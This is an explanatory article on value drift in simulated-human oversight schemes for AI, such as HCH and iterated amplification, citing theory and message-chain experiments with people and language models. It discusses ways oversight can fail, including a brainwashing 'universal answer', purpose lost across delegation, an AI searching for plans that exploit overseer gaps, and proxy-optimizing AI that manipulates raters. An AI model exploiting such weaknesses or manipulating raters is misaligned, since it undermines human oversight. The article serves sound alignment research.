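# Value drift in simulated humans used to oversee AI

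## How simulated humans are used to oversee AI

Several proposals for supervising advanced AI rely on simulated humans. They begin with one real person whose judgement the designers trust, called the *original*. A computer runs many simulations of that person, called *copies*. Each copy answers one question and may hand parts of it to further copies, which may do the same. If every copy keeps the original's values, the system can apply that person's judgement to problems no one person could handle alone. *Value drift* is a shift away from the original's values in what the copies, or the system they form, in effect pursue.

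Nobody has built a system that uses faithful copies of a person to oversee AI. Knowledge of value drift in such systems therefore comes from arguments, small calculations, and experiments on things that resemble them in some respect, such as real people passing messages along a chain or language models playing people. The best-known design comes from Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), first posted in January 2016.

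### Why anyone would simulate an overseer

Training a machine-learning system requires a signal that separates good outputs from bad ones. The rules of Go supply this signal automatically, and a person can supply it for labelling photographs. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses harder tasks that are "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy, advancing the frontier of science, and managing the security of a large computer network. One person can't do these jobs or understand enough of them to judge how well an AI did. Developers could in principle wait for the results, but a system that gets feedback only once every several years learns very slowly. They therefore tend to use a short-term proxy, such as reported user satisfaction, and a system that optimizes the proxy strongly enough may learn to maintain false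 appearances or manipulate the people who give the ratings.

A large enough team of sensible people could judge much of this work. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, gives the example of 1,000 competent people working for ten years to prevent nuclear war. They could make substantial progress, but assembling them would be slow and expensive. An AI assistant that did the equivalent thinking might bring similar benefits much sooner.

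Simulated copies of a person could do the work of such a team without anyone having to be hired. In theory, they would also be easier to manage. Christiano and colleagues point out that the helpers in their proposal have no purpose except to solve the problem they are given, so nobody has to manage incentives, office politics or conflicting preferences. The copies would lose this advantage if their values drifted.

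### One round of amplification and distillation

*Amplification* means letting a person or a model answer a question by consulting many helpers, each of which handles a part. Suppose the question is which of two public transit designs is better. A person deciding at a glance would choose badly. With helpers, she can ask which design is more useful, what each would cost and what might go wrong. The helpers can split those questions further, for example by asking which groups of riders each design serves badly or what comparable projects cost to build. She then weighs the answers and chooses a design. *Distillation* means training one faster model to reproduce what the amplified group does.

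In the version that Christiano and colleagues implemented, one round goes as follows.

1. The person, H, receives a question. H poses a subquestion, the current model X answers it, and H poses the next one with that answer in view. After a fixed number of subquestions H writes a final answer, and the computer stores the whole transcript.
2. A second model, H′, learns from the transcripts to predict H's decisions: which subquestion H would ask next, and what H would answer in the end.
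3. H′ takes H's place. Together with X it produces question-and-answer pairs in bulk, at no cost in human time.
4. X trains on those pairs, and so learns to give the group's answer in one go.

The four steps run in parallel, repeatedly. At the start, X answers at random, so H gets nonsense back and the group does no better than H alone. X then learns to answer the easy questions that H can answer unaided. Once it can, H can combine X's answers to solve slightly harder questions, X learns to answer those, and the process repeats. If all goes well, the final model approximates a huge team of copies of H. It need not think like one, because training discards the division into subquestions and X may reach the same answers in a completely different way.

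The scheme therefore uses a simulated human from the first round, since H′ is already a crude one. It has no written objective. The standard for a good answer is expressed only in how H chooses subquestions and combines the replies, and combining them takes value judgements as well as facts, such as how to compare one group's benefit with another's and which risks to accept. If whoever fills H's role begins to make these judgements differently, no outside score would reveal the change.

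Zhu describes imitation as a way to get each new model started, and relies for most of the safety on a further stage of reinforcement learning, in which the amplified group rates the new model's behaviour, questions it about its reasons, and audits it thoroughly at random moments. On this account, the audit can work because the overseers are always more capable than the model they oversee. Amplification yields a group much stronger than the old model, and distillation yields a new model that is stronger than the old one but weaker than the group. The overseers must also be trustworthy in every round, including later ones, when errors from earlier rounds may have built up. For this Zhu relies on corrigibility, a disposition to stay correctable and to check with the overseer when in doubt.

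### HCH, the ideal that the training aims at

Christiano imagines a man, Hugh, with a machine that answers any question by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without limit. Christiano calls this setup HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". He offers it as the best way he knows to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", but says it has plenty of problems.

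In the comments under the post, Richard Kennaway asked where the work gets done if Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, since a perfect copy of Hugh would do the same. Vaniver agreed that some habits fail this way. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, so does each copy, endlessly, and none of them works on the question. But Hugh can make progress if he answers what he can and splits the rest into smaller questions. Given a mathematical conjecture, for example, he sees that he could prove it if he had three lemmas, and asks for each of them. The copy that receives the first lemma may ask for three smaller ones, and so on until some copy can write down a proof without asking for help. Each copy then returns its proof to whoever asked for it.

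Even so, the original human's character may not determine what the tree concludes. Another commenter, cousin_it, observed that HCH is a fixed point, meaning a pattern of answers that reproduces itself when every copy consults it, and that there may be many such patterns, some of them strange. For example, a tree might be irrationally convinced that God exists and that the proof cannot be communicated, with each copy believing this because the copies it consulted did. Christiano accepted that where the chain of questions never ends, the definition picks out a class of solutions, and someone would have to rule out the bad ones. The same Hugh could therefore give rise to trees with quite different beliefs, and presumably different goals.

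Nobody can run the ideal, because it requires unlimited copies and, as Rafael Harth noted in a comment on the post, a way to pause each copy while its helpers think. Christiano therefore defined versions that real systems could implement. For a prediction algorithm P, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. For a reinforcement learner A, an algorithm that learns by raising a score, max-HCHᴬ is A's output when it maximises the evaluation of a human who has consulted max-HCHᴬ. HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ is defined like HCHᴾ, with a market's forecast in place of P's prediction.

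In HCHᴾ, P predicts a human who sees P's own outputs, faults included. An experimenter can seat a real person at a terminal connected to P, record what she says, and train P on the record. Christiano warns that HCHᴾ is totally different from "P's prediction of HCH", though the two are easy to confuse. P's prediction of HCH is a single guess about what an ideal tree of perfect copies would conclude, and no one can tell P how far off it was because no one has ever seen an answer from that tree. An earlier wording of *Humans consulting HCH* makes the same point about the score-maximising version. The abstract form seemed much more likely to yield good actions, but conventional training won't work because no one can give feedback on the scores that HCH would assign.

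Christiano expects HCHᴾ, the trainable version, to make worse predictions in general. Judging from how it works, one possible reason is that a wrong guess about how the human would answer a small question becomes part of what the next simulated human reads. HCHᴾ could therefore drift from the original human's values even if a tree of perfect copies would not.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, connects HCH to the training procedure. He writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M, and then repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M). With a perfect predictor, this process arrives at HCH, but that would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time, so every real system stops short. Hubinger finds HCH an attractive target because it consists entirely of humans whose conduct the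 designers can control, so all the steering should come from those humans. He also concedes that the humans in the tree might carry out a misaligned policy, by accident or on purpose. Christiano saw a tension that careful instructions do not remove, which is that a more guarded human makes the system more likely to reflect her interests but less capable. He left open whether a prudent person could have both.

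### What a copy remembers

The basic definition of HCH leaves open what happens to a copy after it answers. In *weak HCH*, a copy receives one question, returns one answer and ceases to exist, so any further question goes to a fresh copy that knows nothing of the earlier exchange. In *strong HCH*, a copy keeps its state, and whoever consulted it can ask follow-up questions.

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* reviews ways to divide a piece of thinking among many short-lived workers. It credits these continuing exchanges to Christiano's post *Strong HCH* and describes how they are tracked. Starting an agent yields a pointer, written @1, to a copy that has read nothing yet. A message to @1 returns a reply and a new pointer, @2, to the copy after the exchange. Because @1 still works, the asker can either continue the conversation with @2 or return to @1 and send a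 different first message to a copy that hasn't seen the original one. Messages can also contain pointers, so one copy can put another in touch with a third that already knows the background.

Nobody can save a live worker's state of mind and resume it several times. Ought works around this by giving each message to a different worker, along with the written record so far. It accepts that anything the previous worker was thinking but didn't write down is lost.

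The term "strong HCH" is not used uniformly. Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* defines it as HCH in which questions and answers may contain pointers to arbitrarily large bodies of text, so a copy can handle a document too long to read by opening only the parts it needs. That definition does not mention persistent copies, and Ought treats pointers to text and pointers to agents as separate devices.

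The persistence of copies in strong HCH matters more for value drift than the long documents do. In weak HCH, every copy starts from the same captured state of the original, works for its allotted time and is then discarded, so it has no long career that could harden or exhaust it. A problem in one copy can reach another only through the wording of a question or an answer. In strong HCH, a copy can accumulate experience over many conversations, and if its outlook shifts during one conversation, it will carry that shift into the next.

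### The size of a modest tree

To get a feel for what limited resources would allow, cousin_it proposed a finite case under Christiano's post: each human has one day to think and may put 10 questions to the next level, and there are 10 levels in total. The number of levels is the tree's *depth* and the number of questions per copy is its *branching factor*. There is one copy at the top, 10 on the level below, 100 on the next, and a billion at the bottom, which makes

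1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111 copies.

If each copy works for one day, together they do about 3 million person-years of thinking. Nine in ten copies are on the bottom level and cannot delegate questions further. But any line of delegation from top to bottom includes at most ten copies, so a purpose that becomes slightly less clear at each handover goes through at most nine handovers. Messages can travel further than that if a copy bases its second question on the answer to its first, because something written in one branch can then go up to the parent and down into the next branch.

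Christiano guessed that such a tree could do something in the ballpark of "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if the copies may use pointers. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it objected that one day is not enough to become fluent in calculus and asked what a typical day would look like for a copy at each level, and the exchange ends there. Both positions rest on intuition, but the copy at the top does indeed never get the months in which a student absorbs calculus. Whatever the tree works out beyond what the original knew has to be contained in the messages between copies, each of whom understands only a small part of it. A copy that must act on conclusions it had no time to check therefore depends heavily on whoever wrote them.

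### Three things that go by the name of simulated human

Christiano's Hugh is an exact emulation, meaning a computation that responds to every situation as the real man would, including ones he has never faced. Such an emulation would have his weaknesses as well as his values, so any argument that could unhinge Hugh could unhinge every copy. No emulation of a human mind exists as of 2026.

A less ambitious kind of simulated human only predicts one person's answers. H′ in the 2018 scheme and HCHᴾ are both of this kind. Such a predictor can be right about the questions it was trained on and wrong about others, and it can make mistakes the person never would. Developers can already build rough versions by training or prompting a language model with one person's writings or interviews and having it answer in that person's place.

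In practice, the most common kind of simulated human by far is a general language model that stands in for a person. The model has learned from text by a great many people, and it either plays a particular character or simply takes the human's role. Hubinger says in a footnote that the model M can replace the human in Amp(M) some fixed fraction of the time, or more often when M is confident, and he regards the resulting procedure as effectively the same. But it is the same only as far as M judges as the human would, and where M judges differently, it learns from its own judgments instead of the human's.

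Nearly all the experiments relevant to drift use language models to stand in for humans, while most of the classic arguments are about emulations. If a language model falls out of character after a long conversation, that is little evidence of what a faithful copy of Hugh would do. Evidence that the copy is stable would likewise not reassure someone who uses language models as overseers.

### The experiments of 2018

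Christiano and colleagues tested amplification and distillation on five toy problems. The model had to find where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items is applied up to 64 times; work out the value of a variable from a list of 64 assignments; sum a function over all inputs that match a wildcard pattern; find the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links; and find the root of the tree containing a given point. A hand-written program, rather than a human, played the role of H and split the questions into smaller ones. For example, to find where an item lands after 20 shuffles, the program would ask where it lands after 10, and then where an item in that position lands after another 10.

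With this method, the model learned all five problems almost as fast as one that trained directly on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program, while direct training used tens of millions of examples. This was an encouraging first test of whether learning stays stable when a model trains on targets built from its own answers. According to the paper, the results did not show whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy way in which people would do it.

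The set-up could not have shown value drift either. The program that stood in for H had no values. It applied the same rule on every call and returned a question mark when its helpers gave inconsistent answers. Every problem had a correct answer that did not depend on anyone's preferences, so a helper could only go wrong by making a mistake, which the researchers could count. Accuracy did fall slightly with depth, because an answer at one level requires several correct answers from the level below. The copies also had little room to persuade one another, since the facts in each problem were strings of two to eight symbols from a vocabulary of 10 to 30.

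## What counts as value drift in a simulated human

The fresh, short-lived copies in weak HCH hardly have time to become different people. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes a similar arrangement. He imagines a government that staffs its army, bureaucracy and police with billions of copies of one emulated person, after testing that person's loyalties with exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations. Copies left running might come to want different things because they have different experiences, so the government replaces each one after a short period of work with a fresh copy of the same saved state. Shulman expects this to prevent "ideological drift".

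Value drift could survive a restart because restarting resets the copies but leaves their messages in the system, where other copies act on them. Shulman's scheme could also pass on drift through new snapshots. Some jobs take longer than a copy can work at its best, for example because it has to learn the subject first. For these he suggests saving a new snapshot after the learning and making further copies from that. If the learning changed what the copy cared about, every copy made from the new snapshot inherits the change.

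### Where drift can occur

Drift can occur in one copy, in a line of copies that pass messages to each other, or in the system as a whole.

A single copy may have a whole day to think, as in cousin_it's example, and people sometimes change their minds about what matters within a day, after a conversation or bad news. Deleting the copy limits how long it can act on its new values, but doesn't undo the answer it gave.

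When copies work in sequence, one that has changed its mind can write a message that changes the next copy's mind. In a comment on Christiano's post on HCH, cousin_it described an extreme case, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. Starting each copy fresh doesn't prevent this, because each new copy is as susceptible as the last. The sequence can also drift even if every copy keeps its values. Each copy knows the aim only as the previous one worded it, so some of the purpose may get lost at each handover.

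The system as a whole can go wrong even if every copy is trying to help. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* gives the example of an operator who wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of agents proposes increasing views as a subgoal. Another group pursues that subgoal competently without understanding how it relates to revenue, and ends up counting every view three times, which earns the operator nothing.

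A system that keeps finding new ways to raise the count behaves much as it would if it wanted a high count, even if one could call this a mere blunder that doesn't involve values. The definition of value drift therefore covers what the copies, or the system they form, *in effect* pursue. Neither the designers' intentions nor the training objective determines what that is. Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) warns against equating a system's motives with the objective that training optimized, since evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness and humans mostly aim at other things.

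### Changed values and changed beliefs

A copy can reverse its verdict on a plan while its values stay the same. Suppose it has to approve or reject a plan that an AI has proposed. It counts success as worth 10 and failure as worth −40, and it puts the chance of failure at 30%. The expected value of the plan is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−40) = −5.

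The copy rejects the plan. Then a message convinces it that the chance of failure is only 10%. The plan's expected value becomes 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−40) = 5, so the copy approves it without any change in its values.

A second copy still puts the chance of failure at 30%, but it has come to care less about the people a failure would hurt and now counts failure as −10. Its sum is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4, so it also approves the plan. Only this second copy has drifted, but both copies give the same verdict. One could tell them apart by instructing both to assume a 30% chance of failure. The first would go back to rejecting the plan, and the second would still approve it.

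Some economists have doubted that explaining behaviour ever requires the second kind of change. Richard Bradley's *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009) examines Gary Becker's claim that fixed and universal tastes provide a general framework for explaining people's choices. Bradley compares three models. The simplest explains every change of preference by new information, and the next adds changes in the person's prior beliefs. Both hold fundamental desires fixed, so a copy that fitted either model could not undergo value drift in the strict sense, and correcting its beliefs would always restore its original preferences. Only the third model also lets fundamental desires change.

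The third model seems closer to how people are. News can change what someone wants without showing them a better way to get what they wanted before. A copy that learns it has an hour left to exist might stop caring about the original's long-term projects. Its values would have changed even though the news is true and there is no false belief to correct.

### Errors, fatigue and copies that were wrong from the start

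Christiano defines alignment by what an assistant is trying to do. If the assistant thinks his employer likes apples and goes out to buy some, he is aligned with her even if she prefers oranges. He would still be aligned if he overlooked a bad side effect, or if he built an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. More knowledge would make him a better assistant, but Christiano says it would not make him more aligned. By the same reasoning, a simulated human who gets a question wrong by mistake has not drifted, though the example of the unaligned AI shows that such mistakes can still do harm.

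Unlike an assistant, who serves another person's wishes, a copy of Hugh starts out with Hugh's wishes as its own. If the copy comes to prefer apples, its values have changed, but it might still buy oranges if it remembers that it is working for Hugh and defers to him. A copy's own preferences and its willingness to defer can therefore change separately.

Fatigue counts as a source of error rather than value drift. Shulman discusses it as a matter of productivity, suggesting that output might rise severalfold if every short task started from a copy of the emulation saved at its best. A tired copy may skip a check that a fresh copy would make, but both have the same values. Fatigue can still cause drift in the copies below, without changing the tired copy's own values, if the tired copy words a subquestion carelessly and they take that wording as their aim.

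Distinguishing error from drift matters in practice because the remedies differ. Zhu's FAQ describes *reliability amplification*, which combines agents that are right, say, 80% of the time into a group that is right almost always. If three such agents make unrelated mistakes, a majority vote among them is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time, and with five agents the figure is 94.2%. Voting does not correct a shift in values that all the voters share. Exact copies in the same state would also make the same mistakes on the same question, so designers would have to vary the wording or the starting state for a vote to reduce even ordinary errors. For inputs that make a whole group "go insane", Zhu lists a different remedy, *security amplification*, which tries to shrink the set of such inputs.

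A bad simulation is a different problem from drift. If a model that predicts Hugh's answers gives too little weight to privacy on its first day and just as little on its thousandth, it differs from Hugh but has not drifted. Its developers could find the fault before they use the model by putting the same questions to Hugh, and researchers already measure such gaps in language models that simulate people. Over several rounds of training, though, a fixed fault can turn into drift. Even if no single model changes, when each new one is trained on the previous one's answers and gives privacy slightly less weight, the series moves steadily away from Hugh.

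### Changes the original would accept

Outside AI, people use the term more loosely. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Value drift* defines it as change in the values of an individual or a community. According to the entry, such change can be desirable, because people may become wiser. The entry also gives the example of a person learning that their future self has moved to the opposite end of the political spectrum. Some people would want to prevent that.

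An overseer made of copies of a person could never correct a moral mistake if its values never changed, but it could end up with any values at all if it accepted every change. The usual test is whether a change is *endorsed*, meaning that the original person would accept it after understanding how it came about. The copy's own approval is weak evidence, since a copy that someone has talked into cruelty will probably approve of the change. The original needs to know how the copy changed because the same new conviction can come from a good argument or from ten hours of flattery.

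A copy's values can drift even if the original would approve of each step. Zhu considers an AI assistant that only ever thinks in ways its operator approves of, but accidentally leads him to become a suicide bomber. The operator may find so many kinds of steps acceptable that a series of innocent ones could lead to almost any conclusion. Zhu calls this potentially severe but not a dealbreaker. He argues that a very capable human assistant could have the same effect, and that the more rational the operator is, the fewer conclusions he can be led to this way. The second argument rests on intuition. A stricter test would show the original the whole path at once, along with any equally acceptable path to the opposite conclusion. If such a path exists, the copy's new conviction depends more on the path it happened to take than on the original's values.

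### Which of the original's values?

Value drift in a copy has to be judged against Hugh, the original human, as he is outside the copy's situation. Asking how Hugh would have responded in the copy's place works for a predictor, which can get him wrong, but it can never detect drift in an exact emulation. A message that brainwashes the emulation would have brainwashed Hugh too, so the brainwashed copy would still match him perfectly.

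The simplest standard for measuring drift is Hugh's present answers. Anyone can collect them without a theory of what Hugh would think if he were wiser. But by this standard, every moral improvement counts as drift. The tree is also meant to answer questions Hugh has never considered, and he has no present view on many of them.

Drift could instead be measured against what Hugh would conclude after long reflection. This fits the purpose of HCH, which Christiano offered as a way to specify a human's enlightened judgment. He suggests that HCH could evaluate whether practical systems match that judgment, at least when the human is "suitably prudent and wise". But if the ideal tree defines Hugh's enlightened judgment, it cannot depart from that judgment, however strange its answers become. Asking whether HCH itself drifts therefore requires a separate account of good reflection, and people disagree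 about what that would be. It could mean more information, more time, calmer moods or a different order of arguments, and each might lead Hugh to a different conclusion.

Hugh also changes slightly from week to week, and copies of him that have read different messages differ slightly from each other. Whether this matters depends on two claims that people often conflate. The first is that reflection does not converge, so people who start out slightly different end up with different values however long they think. The second is that values are fragile, meaning that if a powerful agent pursues one set of values very hard, the outcome will be nearly worthless by the standards of a slightly different set. Either claim can be true without the other. Slightly different Hughs might all eventually arrive at the same values, even though they would consider a world shaped by any other values a disaster.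 Or they might arrive at different values and still be quite content with one another's ideal worlds.

If reflection doesn't converge, the reflective yardstick becomes much less useful, more so than the yardstick of present answers. Hugh might have reached any of a range of conclusions, and a copy has drifted only when it lands outside that range. If the range is wide, few conclusions would count as drift. We can still compare present answers, but close agreement is less reassuring, because two copies that differ on one question in a hundred might reach very different conclusions if both went on thinking. Nobody knows how likely this is. Convergence seems more plausible for small variations on one person than for strangers, but that is a guess.

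Fragility makes any gap between the copy's values and Hugh's more harmful, whichever standard reveals it. The harm depends on how strongly something exploits the gap. Two slightly different ideas of honesty lead to the same conduct in nearly every ordinary case and to different conduct in strange ones, which a copy judging ordinary plans might never meet. An overseer is more likely to meet them, because the AI it supervises may be searching for plans that the overseer will approve. A strong enough search could find exactly the cases where the copy's values and Hugh's differ. A copy that still gave some weight to Hugh's wishes, alongside its own new aims, would do much less damage.

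The test for endorsed change looks like the most usable compromise for overseeing AI. Hugh gets the relevant facts and perhaps some days to consider them, and nobody has to know what he would think after centuries of reflection. The test's weakness is that Hugh may be unable to follow what a billion copies worked out. The table applies this test to five cases.

| Case | What changed | Is it value drift? |
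|---|---|---|
| Someone misleads a copy about the facts | Its beliefs | No. With the facts corrected, it returns to its old verdict. |
| A sound moral argument moves a copy | Its values, or its view of what they require | If its values changed, yes, but the change is endorsed if Hugh would accept it on seeing the argument. |
| A copy misrepresents Hugh from the start | Nothing | No. It has a fixed error, which can become drift if later models learn from it. |
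| A copy is tired | Its care and attention | No, unless its careless wording changes what later copies aim at. |
| Unchanged copies produce an answer that serves a wrong aim | What the system in effect pursues | Yes, in the system and in none of the copies. |

The moral argument is the hardest of these to classify, because calling it sound already takes a side. Someone who thinks Hugh's present values are mistaken will welcome the copy's change of mind, while someone who shares those values may think the copy was misled by a clever essay. The last case is easier to classify, but it is harder to detect because an inspector could interview every copy, find Hugh's values intact, replace all the copies with fresh ones as Shulman recommends, and still get the same wrong answer.

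## Loss of purpose along a chain of delegation

Suppose someone asks a well-meaning assistant to make sure a project is going as planned, and the assistant delegates this to another well-meaning assistant, who does the same. According to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, the helper a hundred layers down will by default end up with an extremely distorted version of what the first person cared about. The FAQ says this worry also applies to Christiano's scheme, and that the agents should therefore be corrigible, so that they check with their overseer when in doubt.

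Nobody's values have to change for this to happen, because each helper knows the task only from the last message.

### The handover that loses the purpose

In the FAQ's example of the YouTube operator, one bad handover is enough to lose the original purpose. Suppose the site gets 100 million views a month and advertisers pay $5 for every thousand people they reach, so it earns $500,000 (invented figures). Copy A receives the question "How can YouTube earn more?" It reasons, correctly, that more viewing brings in more advertising money, and asks copy B, "How can we increase the number of views?" Copy B changes the site's rule for recording views so that each one counts three times. The site now reports 300 million views, but advertisers reach the same people and still pay $500,000.

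Copy A chose a sensible subgoal and copy B achieved it. The purpose was lost when A wrote down what it wanted but not why. If A had added "because advertisers pay for each person who watches", B could have seen that triple counting earns nothing.

A copy of a sensible person is less likely than a stranger to answer so literally, because copy B knows what views are for, just as the original does. But this only helps with familiar subgoals. A copy that receives a technical lemma to prove, or a parameter to minimise, may have no idea what it is for. A has a second chance to notice the problem when B's answer comes back. It would reject "count every view three times", but it might well accept a report that "views are up 200%".

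Ought, a research organisation that studies how to divide up thinking, describes this failure in general terms. Each worker does their best in the context they see, and no step looks like a mistake in that context, but some failures go unnoticed because nobody can see the whole task.

### Depth and the number of copies

Suppose each handover preserves 99% of the purpose. This figure is invented, since nobody has measured it for copies of a person. After *n* handovers, 0.99ⁿ is left, which is 90% after 10 and 37% after 100. In a long chain, a small change in the share preserved at each handover greatly changes how much is left at the end.

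| Kept at each handover | Left after 10 | Left after 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |

The loss in this formula depends on the number of handovers, not the number of copies. cousin_it's tree of ten levels has over a billion copies, but each is at most nine handovers from the top, so each keeps at least 0.99⁹ = 91% of the purpose. If every copy could ask 100 questions instead of 10, the bottom level would have a billion times as many copies and the figure would still be 91%. In a single chain of 101 copies, the last copy would be 100 handovers from the first and would keep only 37%.

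The number of copies does matter for ordinary mistakes. Ought notes that the more calls a system makes to its workers, the more likely it is that at least one call fails. If a copy needs ten subanswers and each is independently right 99% of the time, all ten are right only about 90% of the time. Widening the tree increases this risk, but it doesn't take the purpose any further from its source.

Among other assumptions, the multiplication treats purpose as a quantity, and it is unclear what "99%" means. It could mean that every message loses a little detail, which would leave all the copies at the end of a hundred handovers with a vague idea of the aim. It could also mean that one message in a hundred loses the aim completely, so that after a hundred handovers 37% of the lines deliver it intact and the rest deliver something else. With nine handovers, only 9% of lines would fail this second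 way, and a parent who compared several branches could probably spot the one that differed.

The formula also assumes that every handover loses the same fraction and that no copy restores what an earlier one left out, though a copy with common sense may well do so. The direction of the errors also matters. If each of 100 handovers shifts the aim by one unit in a random direction along a line, the shifts mostly cancel and the aim typically ends up about 10 units from where it started, compared with 100 units if all the shifts go the same way. Copies of one person share habits of reading and wording, so I expect their errors to cancel less than those of strangers.

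### People passing messages along a chain

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied such chains in *Remembering* (1932), using a method he called serial reproduction. One person reads a story and later writes it down from memory, and each person after that does the same with the previous person's version. One chain began with "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American tale that his British participants found strange. By the end, the story was much shorter and more coherent, and the ghosts had disappeared, leaving an ordinary account of a fight and a death. Bartlett found that names and numbers were usually lost within a few retellings, and that opinions and conclusions could turn into their opposites.

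*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) used a subject closer to oversight, the benefits and harms of a controversial antibacterial agent called triclosan. The first person in each chain of ten learned about triclosan and passed the information on to the next person. Along the chain, the messages became shorter and less accurate, and they differed more and more from those in other chains. People's sense of the risk was passed on more accurately than the facts, because participants adjusted the message to fit what they already thought and so influenced the next person's judgement. In computer simulations of this process, small biases tended to become more extreme, even when the first message contradicted them.

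These were strangers who had different preconceptions, relayed information, and had no task to carry out. Copies of one person would understand each other better, but they would also all adjust a message in the same direction.

### Where a chain of identical learners ends up

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language evolution by iterated learning with Bayesian agents*, analyzed such a chain mathematically. A Bayesian learner starts with a *prior*, the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing evidence, and updates these probabilities to a *posterior* after seeing evidence. In their model, each learner sees data from the previous learner, picks a hypothesis at random according to its posterior probabilities, and uses that hypothesis to produce data for the next learner. If all the learners have the same prior, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis approaches that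 hypothesis's prior probability as the chain gets longer, whatever the first learner believed.

To apply this to delegation, let the hypotheses be aims that a request might serve. Suppose a copy thinks, before reading anything, that a request has an 80% chance of serving the usual aim and a 20% chance of serving an unusual one. Suppose also that each message points to the right aim 90% of the time. A copy that receives a message pointing to the unusual aim then gives that aim a probability of

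(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%.

If the original has the unusual aim in mind, the first copy adopts it 63% of the time, counting cases where the message is misleading. The third copy adopts it 32% of the time and the tenth about 20%, which is how often a copy would guess that aim without any message.

The general argument is short. Write p(h) for the prior probability of aim h, and p(d|h) for the probability that someone with aim h sends message d. If the current copy holds each aim with its prior probability, the probability that the next copy holds aim h′ is

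Σ_d p(h′|d) Σ_h p(d|h) p(h) = Σ_d p(h′|d) p(d) = p(h′).

Once the chain reaches the prior, it stays there. It reaches the prior from any starting point as long as every aim has some chance of leading to every other.

In a chain of copies of Hugh, each copy interprets the request using Hugh's own prior about what he wants. This is reassuring in one way, because the chain drifts towards what Hugh normally wants and preserves anything he always wants. But it loses whatever was special about this request. If Hugh usually cares about cost but this time cares far more about privacy, the copies at the bottom will tend to work on cost. Interviewing them would be unlikely to reveal the drift, because each would seem like an ordinary Hugh.

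The result depends on each copy picking its aim at random from the posterior. If each copy instead chose the likelier aim, the chain in the example would end up at 50% for each aim, because every copy would follow its message and one message in ten is wrong. If the prior for the usual aim were 95% instead of 80%, no single message could outweigh it, and the unusual aim would vanish at the first handover. Real copies would also have more evidence than one noisy message, so the calculation shows a direction of drift but is little help in estimating its speed.

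### Language models playing telephone

Texts passed along chains of language models also tend towards the models' own defaults. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains of 50 steps with six models and 20 starting texts, repeating each chain five times. At every step the model had to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts became.

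They avoid assuming that language models have priors in the way people do, and look instead for an *attractor*, a value towards which a property moves from many starting points. To find it, they fit a straight line that predicts the final value from the initial one:

final = *I* + *s* × initial.

If *s* is between −1 and 1, repeating the chain brings the property closer and closer to an attractor at *I*/(1 − *s*), and 1 − *s* measures the attractor's strength. With *I* = 0.4 and *s* = 0.2, for example, the attractor is at 0.5 and its strength is 0.8.

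Every combination of model, task and property had such an attractor by this method. Toxicity fell quickly to almost zero. The attractors were weakest when the models only had to rephrase the text and strongest when they had to continue it, so freer instructions led to more drift. The output after one step was also a poor guide to the output after fifty. On one task, Mistral-7B's output looked less toxic than Llama3-8B's at first, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's was much less toxic.

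Random word choice does not seem to be the main cause. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when models always choose the most likely next word, repeated rewriting typically settles on one fixed text or a short cycle of texts. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), which measures how rewriting changes the certainty of claims, found 9–20% more distortion with the same setting.

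In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) studied which details disappear first when AI agents relay a text. They passed a 195-word news article about library renovations through 100 steps using Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, and repeated this 100 times. At each step, they instructed the model to share the important parts with the next AI agent. Of the 26 details they tracked, 8.8 survived on average. The name of the city always survived, while hedged statements typically disappeared after one step.

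The 34% of details left at the end happens to be close to the 37% in the hypothetical calculation, but the losses follow a different pattern. A steady loss of 1% per step would have left 82% of the details after 20 steps. In the experiment, two thirds were gone by then, and most of the rest survived to the end. If the early rate had continued, only about 0.4% would have been left. Later steps lose little because the text has already shrunk to what the model tends to repeat.

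In another of their studies, a balanced text described three views on data privacy and said every approach involved trade-offs. After 100 steps, fewer than one of the three views survived on average, and only 59% of the texts still acknowledged a trade-off. A third study started with ten texts about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain, and all ended up moderately confident. An overseer needs the kinds of detail that were lost, because a copy deciding whether to approve a plan has to know which risks the original considered acceptable and how sure anyone was about them.

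Stronger models with stricter instructions can preserve far more information. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) ran chains of six handovers in which every message had to convey twelve facts about a task, such as the deadline and who was responsible. A strong model kept at least 97% of the facts in every message format, while a small model with 1.5 billion parameters kept 61–82%. When Zeng replaced a person's name with a wrong one halfway along the small model's chains, the wrong name survived to the end in 83–100% of cases, depending on the format. Nothing in the message contradicted the wrong name, so later models could not correct it.

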